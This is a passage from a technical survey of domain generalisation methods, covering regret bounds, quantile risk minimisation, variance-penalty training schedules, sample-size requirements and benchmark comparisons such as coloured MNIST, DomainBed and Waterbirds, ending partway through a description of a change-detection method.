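Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider a weaker adversary, which has to fix all its weights before the game starts.

| Adversary | Weights | Slowest regret growth that any method can guarantee | Method that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the player | Mixtures only | log T | ERM |
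| Responds to the player | Some may be negative | T | None does better |
| Fixes its weights in advance | Some may be negative | √T | ERM with added noise |

The noisy version of ERM minimises the total risk plus a random linear function of the parameters. With negative weights, this objective may not be convex, but the $\sqrt T$ rate assumes that the player can still minimise it. In general this is not feasible, because achieving any regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against this adversary is NP-hard.

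The proof hides a hard problem about networks in the game. A stable set is a set of points in a network with no link between any two of them. Let $A$ be the table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ be a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The smallest value of $\theta^{\top}(I+A)\theta$ is then one divided by the size of the largest stable set. In a chain of three points, for example, the two ends form the largest stable set, and putting ½ on each end gives ½. For a network with $n$ points, this function equals $2R_1-R_2$ for the strongly convex risks

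$$R_1=\tfrac12\,\theta^{\top}(nI+A)\,\theta,\qquad R_2=(n-1)\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

If the adversary plays this combination in every round, a player with low average regret would find the size of the largest stable set to within a factor of two. No efficient method can do that for every network unless P = NP.

### What the game implies for a single round

A hospital that installs a model once is playing a single round. Suppose instead that there are many rounds on the test domain of the original coloured MNIST, and that before each one ERM chooses whichever of the two rules has the lower total error so far. After the two training domains, the colour rule's errors add up to 30 percentage points and the shape rule's to 50, so ERM chooses colour and is wrong on 90% of the first test round. The totals are then 120 and 75, so ERM uses shape in every later round. Compared with using shape throughout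 the test rounds, it makes 65 points more error in total, or 0.65 points per round over 100 rounds. A hospital that installed the model chosen after training would have the 90% error rate for as long as it kept that model.

The regret theorems therefore do not show that ERM is as good as MM-REx or V-REx on the next domain. By definition, the predictor that minimises the MM-REx objective has the lowest worst-case risk over the MM-REx set in a single round, and the ERM predictor generally does not. Rosenfeld and colleagues intend their game to supplement the single-round analysis, which they consider suitable when even one mistake would have very serious consequences.

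The computational difficulty carries over to a single round of MM-REx. Adding a large constant to $R_1$ in the network example, as irreducible noise would, makes $R_1$ the larger risk for every $\theta$. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the MM-REx objective is then $2R_1-R_2$ plus a constant, so minimising it exactly means solving the stable-set problem. This argument does not cover V-REx, which has a different objective. It also concerns only the hardest cases, and gradient methods succeed in the linear models that Wang, Hu and colleagues studied.

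### Quantiles of the risk

Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves doubt that real test domains are chosen to do the most damage. Eastwood and colleagues assume instead that domains are independent draws from a population $Q$. A fixed predictor $f$ then has a distribution of risks, one for each domain that might be drawn. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the predictor with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile, which is the level $t$ that its risk stays within with probability $\alpha$:

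$$\min_{f,\,t}\;t\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha .$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ the method minimises the median risk, and at $\alpha=1$ it minimises the worst risk among domains that can occur. In the example with one rare domain in 20, it chooses colour at $\alpha=0.9$ and shape at $\alpha=0.99$.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with the same structure as the example of dust exposure ($X_1$), lung damage ($Y$) and breathlessness ($X_2$). The noise in the target has variance 2 everywhere, and the variance $v$ of the effect's noise is random, with $\log v$ following a standard normal distribution. The best predictors have the form $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$ and the risk

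$$2(1-b)^2+b^2v .$$

Since this rises with $v$, its $\alpha$-quantile is its value at the $\alpha$-quantile of $v$, written $v_\alpha$. The best weight is therefore $b=2/(2+v_\alpha)$.

| Aim | Weight on breathlessness | Risk in the median domain | Risk in the 99th-percentile domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | 0.55 | 0.71 | 3.49 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.77 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 2.13 |
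| α = 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| α approaching 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the median domain, the causal predictor (last row) has three times the lowest possible risk. At the 99th percentile, its risk is still higher than that of the predictor for $\alpha=0.99$, and it does better only in even rarer domains. Eastwood and colleagues found that, with 1,000 training domains and 200,000 examples from each, the predictor for each $\alpha$ had the lowest risk at the $\alpha$-quantile. With fewer domains, the estimated quantiles were less accurate.

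### Beyond the largest training risk

In practice the population is unknown and there are only $m$ training risks. Taken at face value, they imply that no domain can have a higher risk than the worst one in training. Eastwood and colleagues avoid this by kernel smoothing, which replaces each observed risk with a small bell curve centred on it. The estimated probability that a new domain's risk is at most $x$ is then

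$$\hat F(x)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-R_e}{h}\right),\qquad h=\left(\frac{4}{3m}\right)^{1/5}\hat\sigma,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training risks, with $m-1$ in place of $m$ as the divisor. This formula for the width $h$ is one of several they consider.

If three domains have log losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the smoothed 95% quantile is 1.08 and the 99% quantile is 1.28. Fitting a single normal distribution to the same three risks gives 0.99 and 1.20. The data give no reason to prefer either pair, because the highest observed loss is 0.8 and any estimate above it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

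With a single normal distribution, the objective is

$$\bar R+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma ,$$

which is RVP with a strength that depends on $\alpha$. In the original coloured MNIST, the colour rule's training errors of 20% and 10% have a mean of 15% and a $\hat\sigma$ of 7.1 points. The objective therefore prefers the shape rule once $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ exceeds 1.41, which means an $\alpha$ above 0.92.

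As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ grows without limit and the method requires equal risks. To prove this, let $R_0$ be the risk of some predictor with equal training risks, and $R_*$ the lowest mean risk of any predictor. The chosen predictor's objective cannot exceed $R_0$, so

$$\hat\sigma\le\frac{R_0-R_*}{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)} .$$

The same happens with kernel smoothing if $h$ can reach zero only when the risks are equal. Some common choices of $h$ do not meet this condition. If five domains have risks of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the median pairwise distance is zero, so a width based on it is zero even though the risks differ.

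Near this limit, $\alpha$ is no longer useful as a probability. If $R_0-R_*$ is 0.10, as with the two rules in coloured MNIST, the inequality guarantees a $\hat\sigma$ below 0.01 only when $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ exceeds 10. The implied chance of a worse domain is then less than one in $10^{23}$, a probability too small for any collection of training domains to support.

### RVP's tuning rule

Xie and colleagues also derive the strength of the RVP penalty from a probability, but their probability concerns the average risk over all domains. They treat the $m$ training domains as random draws and take each domain's risk as known exactly. By the central limit theorem, for a fixed predictor and large $m$,

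$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R_e]\le\bar R+\kappa s\big)\approx\Phi(\sqrt m\,\kappa).$$

For 97.5% confidence, this gives $\kappa=1.96/\sqrt m$, or about 1.13 for three domains. With so few domains, however, the bound covers the average risk only about 87% of the time if the risks follow a normal distribution.

A hospital about to install a model needs to know the model's risk at its own site, which can be far above the average. The table shows how often the rule's bound covers the risk on one new domain, and the $\kappa$ needed to cover it 97.5% of the time. The figures again assume normally distributed risks and a fixed predictor.

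| Training domains | κ from the rule | Chance of covering one new domain | κ needed for 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 75% | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 75% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 71% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 58% | 2.0 |

Adding training domains makes the rule less protective for any one new domain. It reduces the uncertainty about the average, and therefore $\kappa$, but not the spread between domains. With very many domains, the bound approaches the average, and half of all new domains would have a risk above it.

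Training weakens both kinds of guarantee further. The calculations assume that the predictor was fixed before anyone drew the domains, but RVP chooses the predictor that minimises the bound on those same domains. If a large network brings every training risk close to zero, the bound is also close to zero, whatever the true risk. Measuring the risks on domains kept out of training would make the calculation valid again, but someone with three domains can hardly leave any out.

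### What three or four domains can show

Even for a fixed predictor, a handful of domains gives little information about how much its risk varies between domains. The second column below assumes normally distributed risks, while the other two hold for any continuous distribution.

| Training domains | Estimated standard deviation as a share of the true one (95% range) | Chance that the largest training risk reaches the true 90% quantile | Chance that a new domain exceeds every training risk |
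|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% to 192% | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | 27% to 177% | 34% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% to 145% | 65% | 9% |
| 29 | 74% to 126% | 95% | 3% |

If the risks at three hospitals have an estimated standard deviation of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.026 to 0.31. It takes 299 domains to be 95% sure that the largest training risk reaches the true 99% quantile. Eastwood and colleagues accept that datasets with only four to six domains do not allow a meaningful comparison of quantiles. With so few domains, they say, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the method is, but its value has a less precise meaning.

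Rare domains cause the most trouble. In the population where colour misleads in one domain out of 20, three random training domains are all of the common kind 86% of the time. The colour rule then has a risk of 15% in each of them. ERM, group DRO, V-REx and quantile risk minimisation all choose it because its risks are equal and lower than the shape rule's. A 95% chance of including at least one rare domain requires 59 training domains.

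Having few training domains also makes it hard to test whether a new domain belongs to the same population. If it does, and there are $m$ training domains, the new domain has the highest risk with probability $1/(m+1)$. With three training hospitals, this probability is a quarter, so finding the highest risk at a fourth hospital is weak evidence that the hospital is different. A test based on ranks alone can reach the usual 5% significance level for a single new domain only if there are at least 19 training domains.

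Eastwood and colleagues suggest making the assumption true by design. One would train on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals with the desired $\alpha$, then install the model at all US hospitals. The stated risk level would hold at roughly a fraction $\alpha$ of them. This is sound as long as the population stays the same, but it doesn't cover hospitals that open later. Most collections of domains are also not random samples, since hospitals that share data often share funders and suppliers.

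### How many domains are enough

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives the most general answer. Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that domains are random draws from a population and that some available classifier has an error rate well below a threshold $\tau$, such as 30%, on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. They want to find a classifier whose error is at most $\tau$ on all but a small share $\gamma$ of the population of domains. A low average error would not be enough, because an average of 25% could mean no errors on three quarters of the domains and 100% error on the rest.

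A case with only $N$ classifiers shows where the numbers come from. A classifier that exceeds the threshold on more than a share $\gamma$ of the population passes on all $m$ training domains with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^m$. The chance that any such classifier passes is therefore at most

$$N(1-\gamma)^m .$$

With $\gamma=10\%$ and a 5% chance of failure, one classifier requires 29 domains and 1,000 classifiers require 94.

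For an unlimited number of classifiers, Dwork and colleagues replace $\log N$ with what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains that the classifiers can split in every possible way, meaning that for each subset, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\varepsilon$ on the domains in the subset and above $\tau$ on the others. Here $\varepsilon$ is a chosen margin. Splitting $k$ domains in every way takes at least $2^k$ classifiers, so the two rules in coloured MNIST have a dimension of at most 1.

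The domain shattering dimension determines the number of domains needed, up to logarithmic factors. It is at most a constant times $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. For large networks, $d$ is so large that this bound is of little practical use. The domain shattering dimension can still be small, and it is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently alike.

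The method behind this guarantee minimises the largest error across the training domains, as group DRO does, and doesn't require equal risks. If domains are random draws and there are enough of them, high-risk kinds of domain will usually appear in training, so keeping the largest risk low is sufficient. Equal risks add a benefit only when the new domain may lie beyond anything in the sample.

### How many examples per domain

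These counts apply when each domain's risk is known exactly. With 100 examples and a true error rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so domains with identical risks will appear to differ. In a theorem about their estimated quantile, Eastwood and colleagues separate the error in the estimated risk level, which comes from having too few examples per domain, from the error in the probability attached to that level, which comes from having too few domains.

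*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) requires accurate estimates on all $m$ training domains at once, so it allots each domain $1/m$ of the total failure probability. Each domain therefore needs more examples as the number of domains grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single fixed predictor's error rate on every domain to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 960 examples per domain with three domains and about 1,660 with 100.

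Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, reaches the opposite conclusion, because that analysis concerns the average over the domains, where errors in individual domains partly cancel. The number of examples needed per domain has the form

$$n\ge\frac{a}{\varepsilon^2m}+\frac{b}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated average excess loss on the training data. The first term falls as the number of domains grows, but the second is a floor that no number of domains removes. The constant $a$ depends on the confidence level and the range of the loss, while $b$ depends on the VC dimension and on how clearly the inputs determine the labels. Since $b$ includes an unspecified constant, the formula gives the shape of the trade-off but no actual numbers.

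The result also assumes that one classifier is best in every domain, an assumption Zheng explicitly sets out to avoid. The proof treats the classifier trained on the pooled data as at least as good, on average, as a separate classifier fitted to each domain. If two hospitals have the same scans but record opposite labels, each hospital's own best classifier makes no mistakes, while any shared classifier is wrong half the time on average, however much data there is.

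A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), argues that stronger regularisation gives tighter guarantees when data are scarce. However, its bound on the gap between true and measured risk is too small by a factor that grows with the number of domains. With 30 domains and a classifier that is right half the time, the gap would exceed the bound in about 47% of samples, while the theorem allows 5%.

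Both of Zheng's bounds for new domains contain another term, which measures the distance between the test and training distributions. For error rates, this term is at least $2\sqrt2$ times the average Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions that do not overlap. In coloured MNIST, the test domain's distances from the two training domains are 0.52 and 0.61, so the term is at least 1.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing there, even with more training data.

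## The variance penalty in training and on benchmarks

The theory of equal risks describes the predictor that minimises an objective. In practice, a network has to reach that predictor by gradient descent on batches of data, and the designer has to choose the penalty strength without seeing the test domain. Both difficulties greatly affect how well V-REx works.

### The training step

Each V-REx training step has five parts:

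1. Draw a batch of $b$ examples from each of the $m$ training domains.
2. Compute the average loss $\hat R_e$ on each domain's batch.
3. Compute the sum and the variance of these $m$ averages.
4. Set the penalty weight $\beta_t$ for this stage of training, usually low at first and much higher later.
5. Update the parameters with the gradient of $\sum_e\hat R_e+\beta_t\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_m)$.

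A training step with the variance penalty takes little more computation than an ERM step, because both need the loss on every example and one backward pass through the network. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage of RVP too, since its penalty involves no maximisation or gradients. IRMv1, by contrast, penalises a derivative of the risk.

Raising $\beta_t$ suddenly also makes the gradient much larger. Krueger and colleagues therefore lowered the learning rate in proportion when they raised the penalty in their experiments on timing.

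### When to raise the penalty

Krueger and colleagues found V-REx and IRM very sensitive to when the penalty is increased. On coloured MNIST, the best schedule kept the penalty low for about 100 epochs and then raised it in one jump. An exponential schedule did significantly worse, though its test accuracy stayed above 50%.

A strong penalty from the start of training favours a constant predictor. Suppose that a network has learned only to use colour, and gives a probability of 60% to the label that the colour suggests. Its log losses in the two training domains are 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.69 in both for a constant predictor. The network's summed risk is lower by 0.24, but it incurs a penalty because its two risks differ. If $\beta$ is above about 590, this penalty outweighs the lower risk, and the constant predictor has the lower V-REx objective. In one search for good settings, Krueger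 and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 100 to 1,000,000, and most of that range is above this threshold.

Relying on shape instead of colour would incur no penalty, but the network learns colour first. In a run by Krueger and colleagues, accuracy reached 85% in training and 15% at test after a few epochs, as expected from the colour rule. Accuracy on greyscale versions of the digits continued to improve after that. Delaying the penalty therefore gives the network time to learn about shape, which it can use once the penalty discourages relying on colour.

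Waiting too long causes the opposite problem. A large network can eventually memorise its training examples, including the wrong labels, and all its training risks then approach zero. The weights that V-REx gives to the domains show what happens to the penalty. With two domains and $\beta=100$, they are

$$w_e=1+100\,(R_e-\bar R).$$

The ideal ERM predictor for coloured MNIST has log losses of 0.423 and 0.286 on the two training domains, so V-REx gives them weights of 7.85 and −5.85. If memorisation reduces the losses to 0.012 and 0.010, the weights become 1.1 and 0.9, and the V-REx step is almost an ERM step. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that long training with ERM, whose loss includes neither penalty, brings both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties close to zero on this task.

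Krueger and colleagues propose a way to time the jump in the penalty using only the training domains. It compares accuracy on the training images with accuracy on held-out validation images that have the same mix of colours and labels. No rule based on colour and shape can be right on more than 85% of such images, so training accuracy above 85% suggests memorisation. Test accuracy was highest when the penalty rose just as the gap between training and validation accuracy began to open. They found this pattern in coloured MNIST runs and say it still needs to be tested on a different task.

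Stronger regularisation, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues needed for group DRO, can also keep the training risks informative. But *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* found a conflict between fitting the data and equalising the risks at many penalty weights, and neither a schedule nor regularisation removes it. A schedule only lets the network learn useful features before the conflict begins.

### Noise from small batches

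The variance in step 3 comes from batch averages, which differ by chance even when the true risks are equal. If $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the losses within a domain, then the expected variance of the batch averages is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_m)\big]=\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{b}.$$

The second term does not average out over many steps, so it acts as an additional penalty on the variance of losses within domains. On coloured MNIST this penalty favours the colour rule, whose errors have an average variance of 0.125 within a domain, compared with 0.1875 for the shape rule. The table shows how this penalty affects the choice between the rules when the risks are error rates.

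| Examples per domain in a batch | Expected variance, colour rule | Expected variance, shape rule | V-REx prefers shape when β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.0025 | 0 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 99 |
| 25 | 0.0050 | 0.0038 | 160 |
| 16 | 0.0064 | 0.0059 | 366 |
| 12 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | Never |

With 12 examples from each domain, the noise outweighs the real difference in risk and no value of $\beta$ leads to the shape rule. Larger batches reduce the problem. Estimating $\bar\sigma^2$ from each batch and subtracting the second term makes the variance estimate correct on average but leaves it just as noisy from one step to the next.

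### The original results on coloured MNIST

In their main experiment, Krueger and colleagues used Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM settings and changed only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The greyscale network receives no colour information, and 75% is the highest accuracy any shape-based rule can achieve.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
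| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Greyscale network | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

V-REx beat ERM by more than 50 percentage points in test accuracy and came within about 4 points of the network given no colour information. Its lead over IRM was smaller than the margin of error on the IRM result. ERM and group DRO both exceeded 85% accuracy in training, so they must have memorised some of the flipped labels as well as learning the colour rule.

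The methods that did well did so partly because they were tuned on the test domain. The results therefore show that a variance penalty can make a network ignore colour with the right settings, but not that a designer without test data would find those settings.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of datasets and training code that makes the choice of settings part of the comparison. They found that no method reliably beat ERM under these conditions. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on the four datasets that needed the least compute. They chose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and took the ERM and IRM results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

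| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |

V-REx and ERM were almost level. On coloured MNIST, the lead of more than 50 points shrank to 0.1.

Part of the change on coloured MNIST comes from the way DomainBed computes the score. Each of the three domains serves as the test domain in turn, and the score is the average accuracy. If the test domain is one of the two where colour usually agrees with the label, the training data include the domain where it usually disagrees. Colour then helps little in the pooled data, so even ERM learns the shape rule and is right up to 75% of the time. ERM learns the colour rule only when the reversed domain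 is the test domain, and it is then right 10% of the time. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to the reported 52%. V-REx has almost the same score, so it presumably relied on colour in the third case as well.

The rest of the change comes from model selection. On held-out data from the two original training domains, the colour rule is right 85% of the time and the shape rule at most 75%. Selecting among many trained networks by this accuracy therefore always picks one that uses colour. The better a penalty stops networks from using colour, the less likely those networks are to be selected.

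Setting aside a training domain for validation would not help here. With only two training domains, this would leave one to train on and so no risk variance to penalise, and the colour rule would still perform best on the held-out domain.

A designer could instead select by the MM-REx objective on the validation errors. This selects shape without any test data, but only if $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. The designer still has to decide how far beyond the training domains to extrapolate, and validation data cannot determine that.

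Selecting models by training-domain accuracy probably also favours weak penalties on the photograph datasets. If so, V-REx and ERM perform almost equally partly because the penalty had very little effect in some runs.

An earlier experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows how choosing settings by test accuracy can exaggerate a method's advantage. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, and chose the batch size, learning rate and penalty weight by test accuracy on VLCS. V-REx averaged 73.3% and ERM 71.6%. When they applied the same settings to PACS without further tuning, V-REx's lead fell from 1.7 points to 0.5 (71.1% against 70.6%). Differences between the datasets may explain part of the drop, but the search also covered six penalty weights, a setting ERM does not have, which gave V-REx more chances to match the test data by luck.

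### Penalty strength on PACS and VLCS

Xie and colleagues tested RVP with the DomainBed code but scored it differently. They trained on three domains for 5,000 steps, tracked the lowest accuracy across all four domains, and recorded the highest value it reached. This measures accuracy on the worst domain directly, but it uses test data to decide when to stop.

With a penalty weight of 1.13, set by Xie and colleagues' tuning rule, RVP averaged 87.0% on PACS over the four choices of held-out domain, compared with 86.7% for group DRO and 86.2% for ERM. On VLCS, the averages were 73.1%, 72.6% and 72.9%, respectively. Results for a single held-out domain typically varied by 1 to 2 points between repetitions, so these leads are weak evidence that RVP is better. Xie and colleagues suggest that the domains in VLCS may be too similar for such methods to help.

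The effect of a much stronger penalty is clearer. The table averages their PACS results in the same way.

| Penalty weight | V-REx | RVP | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 70.7 |

At a weight of 100, all three methods did worse than ERM on PACS. Xie and colleagues average the risks instead of adding them, which lowers the weight V-REx needs to favour shape on coloured MNIST from 80 to 40. A weight of 100 is therefore reasonable for coloured MNIST but harmful for PACS. Raising the weight on PACS also lowered the best accuracy achievable when test data was used to select the model, so poor model selection cannot fully explain the lack of benefit.

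### Simulated control and mechanics

The control tasks of Krueger and colleagues are closer to the assumptions behind V-REx, because the test domain goes further in the direction in which the training domains differ. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent learns to move. The agent observes the body's state with added noise, plus one or two noise-free state variables multiplied by a scaling factor that is 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 3 at test.

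The scaled variables are a spurious feature. During training, the agent has the additional task of predicting rewards, and the scaled variables are more useful for this than the ordinary observations because they have no noise. But the relation between these variables and the reward changes with the scaling factor.

Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty weight and its timing on one task, balancing a pole on a cart, and used the same settings on two others, a walking figure and a finger that spins an object. REx did better than IRM and ERM on these two tasks, over 10 runs each. This is a cleaner test than the one on coloured MNIST because the settings came from a different task. But it is small, and they report the results only as learning curves.

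Most benchmarks for these methods involve classification. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, built six regression benchmarks from simulations of stretched materials. The stiffness of each block of material follows the pattern of a handwritten digit, and the model predicts the energy stored by the stretching. In the benchmark for covariate shift, the digit is 100 or 90 times as stiff as its surroundings in the two training domains, and 75 or 50 times as stiff in the two test domains. Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with REx, IRM and a method that aligns gradients across domains. The three alternatives did better than ERM in most cases, but none was robust to every kind of shift tested.

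### Pretrained networks and newer methods

By 2025, methods that make better use of pretrained networks were well ahead of both ERM and V-REx on the standard image benchmarks. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared about 30 methods, all using ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these methods in per cent.

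| Method | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2 | 67.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| V-REx | 84.9 | 66.4 |
| CORAL (matches features) | 86.2 | 68.7 |
| Risk distribution matching | 87.2 | 67.3 |
| SWAD (combines models) | 88.1 | 70.6 |
| MIRO (preserves pretrained features) | 88.4 | 72.4 |
| DCCL (Wei and colleagues) | 89.1 | 73.5 |

V-REx scores 0.7 points higher than ERM on PACS and 1.2 points lower on OfficeHome. Most of the baseline figures appear to come from earlier papers, and such figures vary from paper to paper. ERM scores 84.2% on PACS here but 85.7% in the comparison by Krueger and colleagues, a difference about twice as large as V-REx's lead.

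The gains of 4 to 6 points at the bottom of the table come from methods that do not need domain labels. DCCL, for instance, trains the network to give similar representations to pictures of the same class, while keeping those representations close to those of the pretrained network. Wei and colleagues suggest that earlier methods made poor use of the domain labels. Alternatively, the domain labels in these datasets may contain little useful information, because a change of style from photograph to sketch does not make any particular shortcut fail consistently.

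The newer methods also lead on Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, where ERM reached 47.8%, the best earlier method 52.9% and DCCL 53.7%.

### Satellites and camera traps

PACS and OfficeHome have only four domains each, which is too few for a method based on the distribution of risks. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two larger datasets with shifts that occur in practice. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with years as the training domains. iWildCam contains camera-trap images of 182 species, with 64 camera locations as the training domains. The main comparison includes quantile risk minimisation and risk distribution matching, which are closely related to V-REx and group DRO, but not V-REx or group DRO themselves.

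| Method | FMoW accuracy | FMoW, worst region | iWildCam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 ± 1.0 | 30.7 ± 1.9 | 42.3 ± 5.5 |
| IRM | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 29.1 ± 1.8 | 34.6 ± 10.1 |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 28.9 ± 1.6 | 40.8 ± 6.6 |
| Risk distribution matching | 47.2 ± 1.2 | 29.6 ± 1.7 | 39.4 ± 7.7 |
| LADDER, equal weights | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 30.5 ± 1.2 | 44.4 ± 1.0 |
| LADDER | 50.2 ± 0.3 | 31.5 ± 0.7 | 61.7 ± 1.8 |

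Neither method related to V-REx clearly improved on ERM. Both had slightly lower average accuracy than ERM in the worst region of FMoW, a measure that a cautious method should improve. All the differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs.

LADDER, the method of Jiang and colleagues, learns shared features but fits a separate classifier to each training domain instead of one for all domains. It averages the classifiers' outputs, weighting each by how closely the images from its training domain resemble those from the test domain. LADDER therefore needs unlabelled images from the test domain, which the strict definition of domain generalisation does not allow.

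On FMoW, this information hardly matters, since equal weights give most of the gain. On iWildCam, it raises accuracy from 44.4% to 61.7%. Part of the reason may be that different locations have different animals, so the best guess for a blurred shape depends on where the camera is. A single predictor with equal risks at every location cannot use these differences. The gain is uneven across species. On a score that counts every species equally, LADDER got 11.6%, about the same as ERM's 11.2%.

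### Groups without labels

Group DRO works well when the groups are known and the test groups are the same as those in training. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, but the smallest training group, with 56 of 4,795 images, contradicts this pattern. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from earlier papers in which ERM classifies 74.9% of the worst group correctly and group DRO 91.4%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the misleading cue, the figures are 46.9% and 88.9%.

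These gains are far larger than any on DomainBed, probably because the task is different. The rare groups occur in training, so group DRO only needs to give them more weight and does not have to extrapolate. But it requires a group label for every training image. ProME avoids this by applying the variance and IRMv1 penalties to its two inferred domains. It then refits the network's last layer on a smaller validation set that does have group labels, giving each group equal weight.

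Wang, Li and colleagues tested parts of this procedure separately on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Where the two domains come from | Penalties | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current network, similarity to own class | Yes | 78.9 ± 3.6 | 90.3 ± 1.8 |
| Current network, similarity to own class | No | 73.0 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 1.7 |
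| Current network, size of loss | Yes | 81.2 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.2 |
| Separate frozen network | Yes | 69.0 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 1.0 |

Before refitting, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points. With domains inferred from a separate frozen network, they gave a lower average than no penalty at all, so their value depends on how good the split is. After refitting, the 6-point advantage disappeared. In every case, the network had evidently learned features that distinguish the birds, and the penalties mainly affected how the last layer used them. The experiment does not separate the variance penalty from the IRMv1 penalty, so either could account for the improvement before refitting.

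A designer who has a validation set with group labels can therefore get most of the benefit without a variance penalty, provided the labels cover enough examples of the rare group. When Wang, Li and colleagues refitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead, with only 56 images in the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% rather than 92.5%.

### Language models

The same comparison includes CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. The comments are grouped by the identities they mention, such as a religion or a gender. With BERT, a small language model from 2018, worst-group accuracy was 55.6% for ERM, 70.0% for group DRO and 78.7% for ProME. The first two figures come from earlier papers that used their own training procedures, so ProME's lead over group DRO may be partly due to differences in training. In a shorter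 run, four variants of ProME differed by 10.0 points before refitting and 0.3 points afterwards, the same pattern as on Waterbirds.

These are classifiers with a fixed set of answers. The evidence is less favourable to V-REx for a model that writes its own answers, since the penalty lowered accuracy on safety prompts in the experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues. Their domains used different marking schemes, so a difference in risk is harder to interpret there than on CivilComments, where every group has the same kind of label and the same loss.

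### When there are no separate domains

Some data have no natural division into domains. Outdoor light, for instance, changes continuously over a day. If a designer splits a day's recordings at noon, each half contains both dim and bright light. A model that fails in dim light may then have the same risk on both halves, in which case the V-REx variance penalty would be zero despite the failure.

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, uses the order in which the data arrived instead of domain labels. The method trains a network's internal features so that a statistical detector cannot tell that conditions changed over time. The detector works as follows:

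1. For each example, measure the distance from its features to those of the most similar example so far.
2. Rank this distance among the distances for all examples up to that point. Without any change over time, every rank is equally likely.
3. Let an imaginary gambler bet that the ranks are not uniform. If nothing has changed, the gambler's capital exceeds 20 times the initial stake with a probability of at most 5%.

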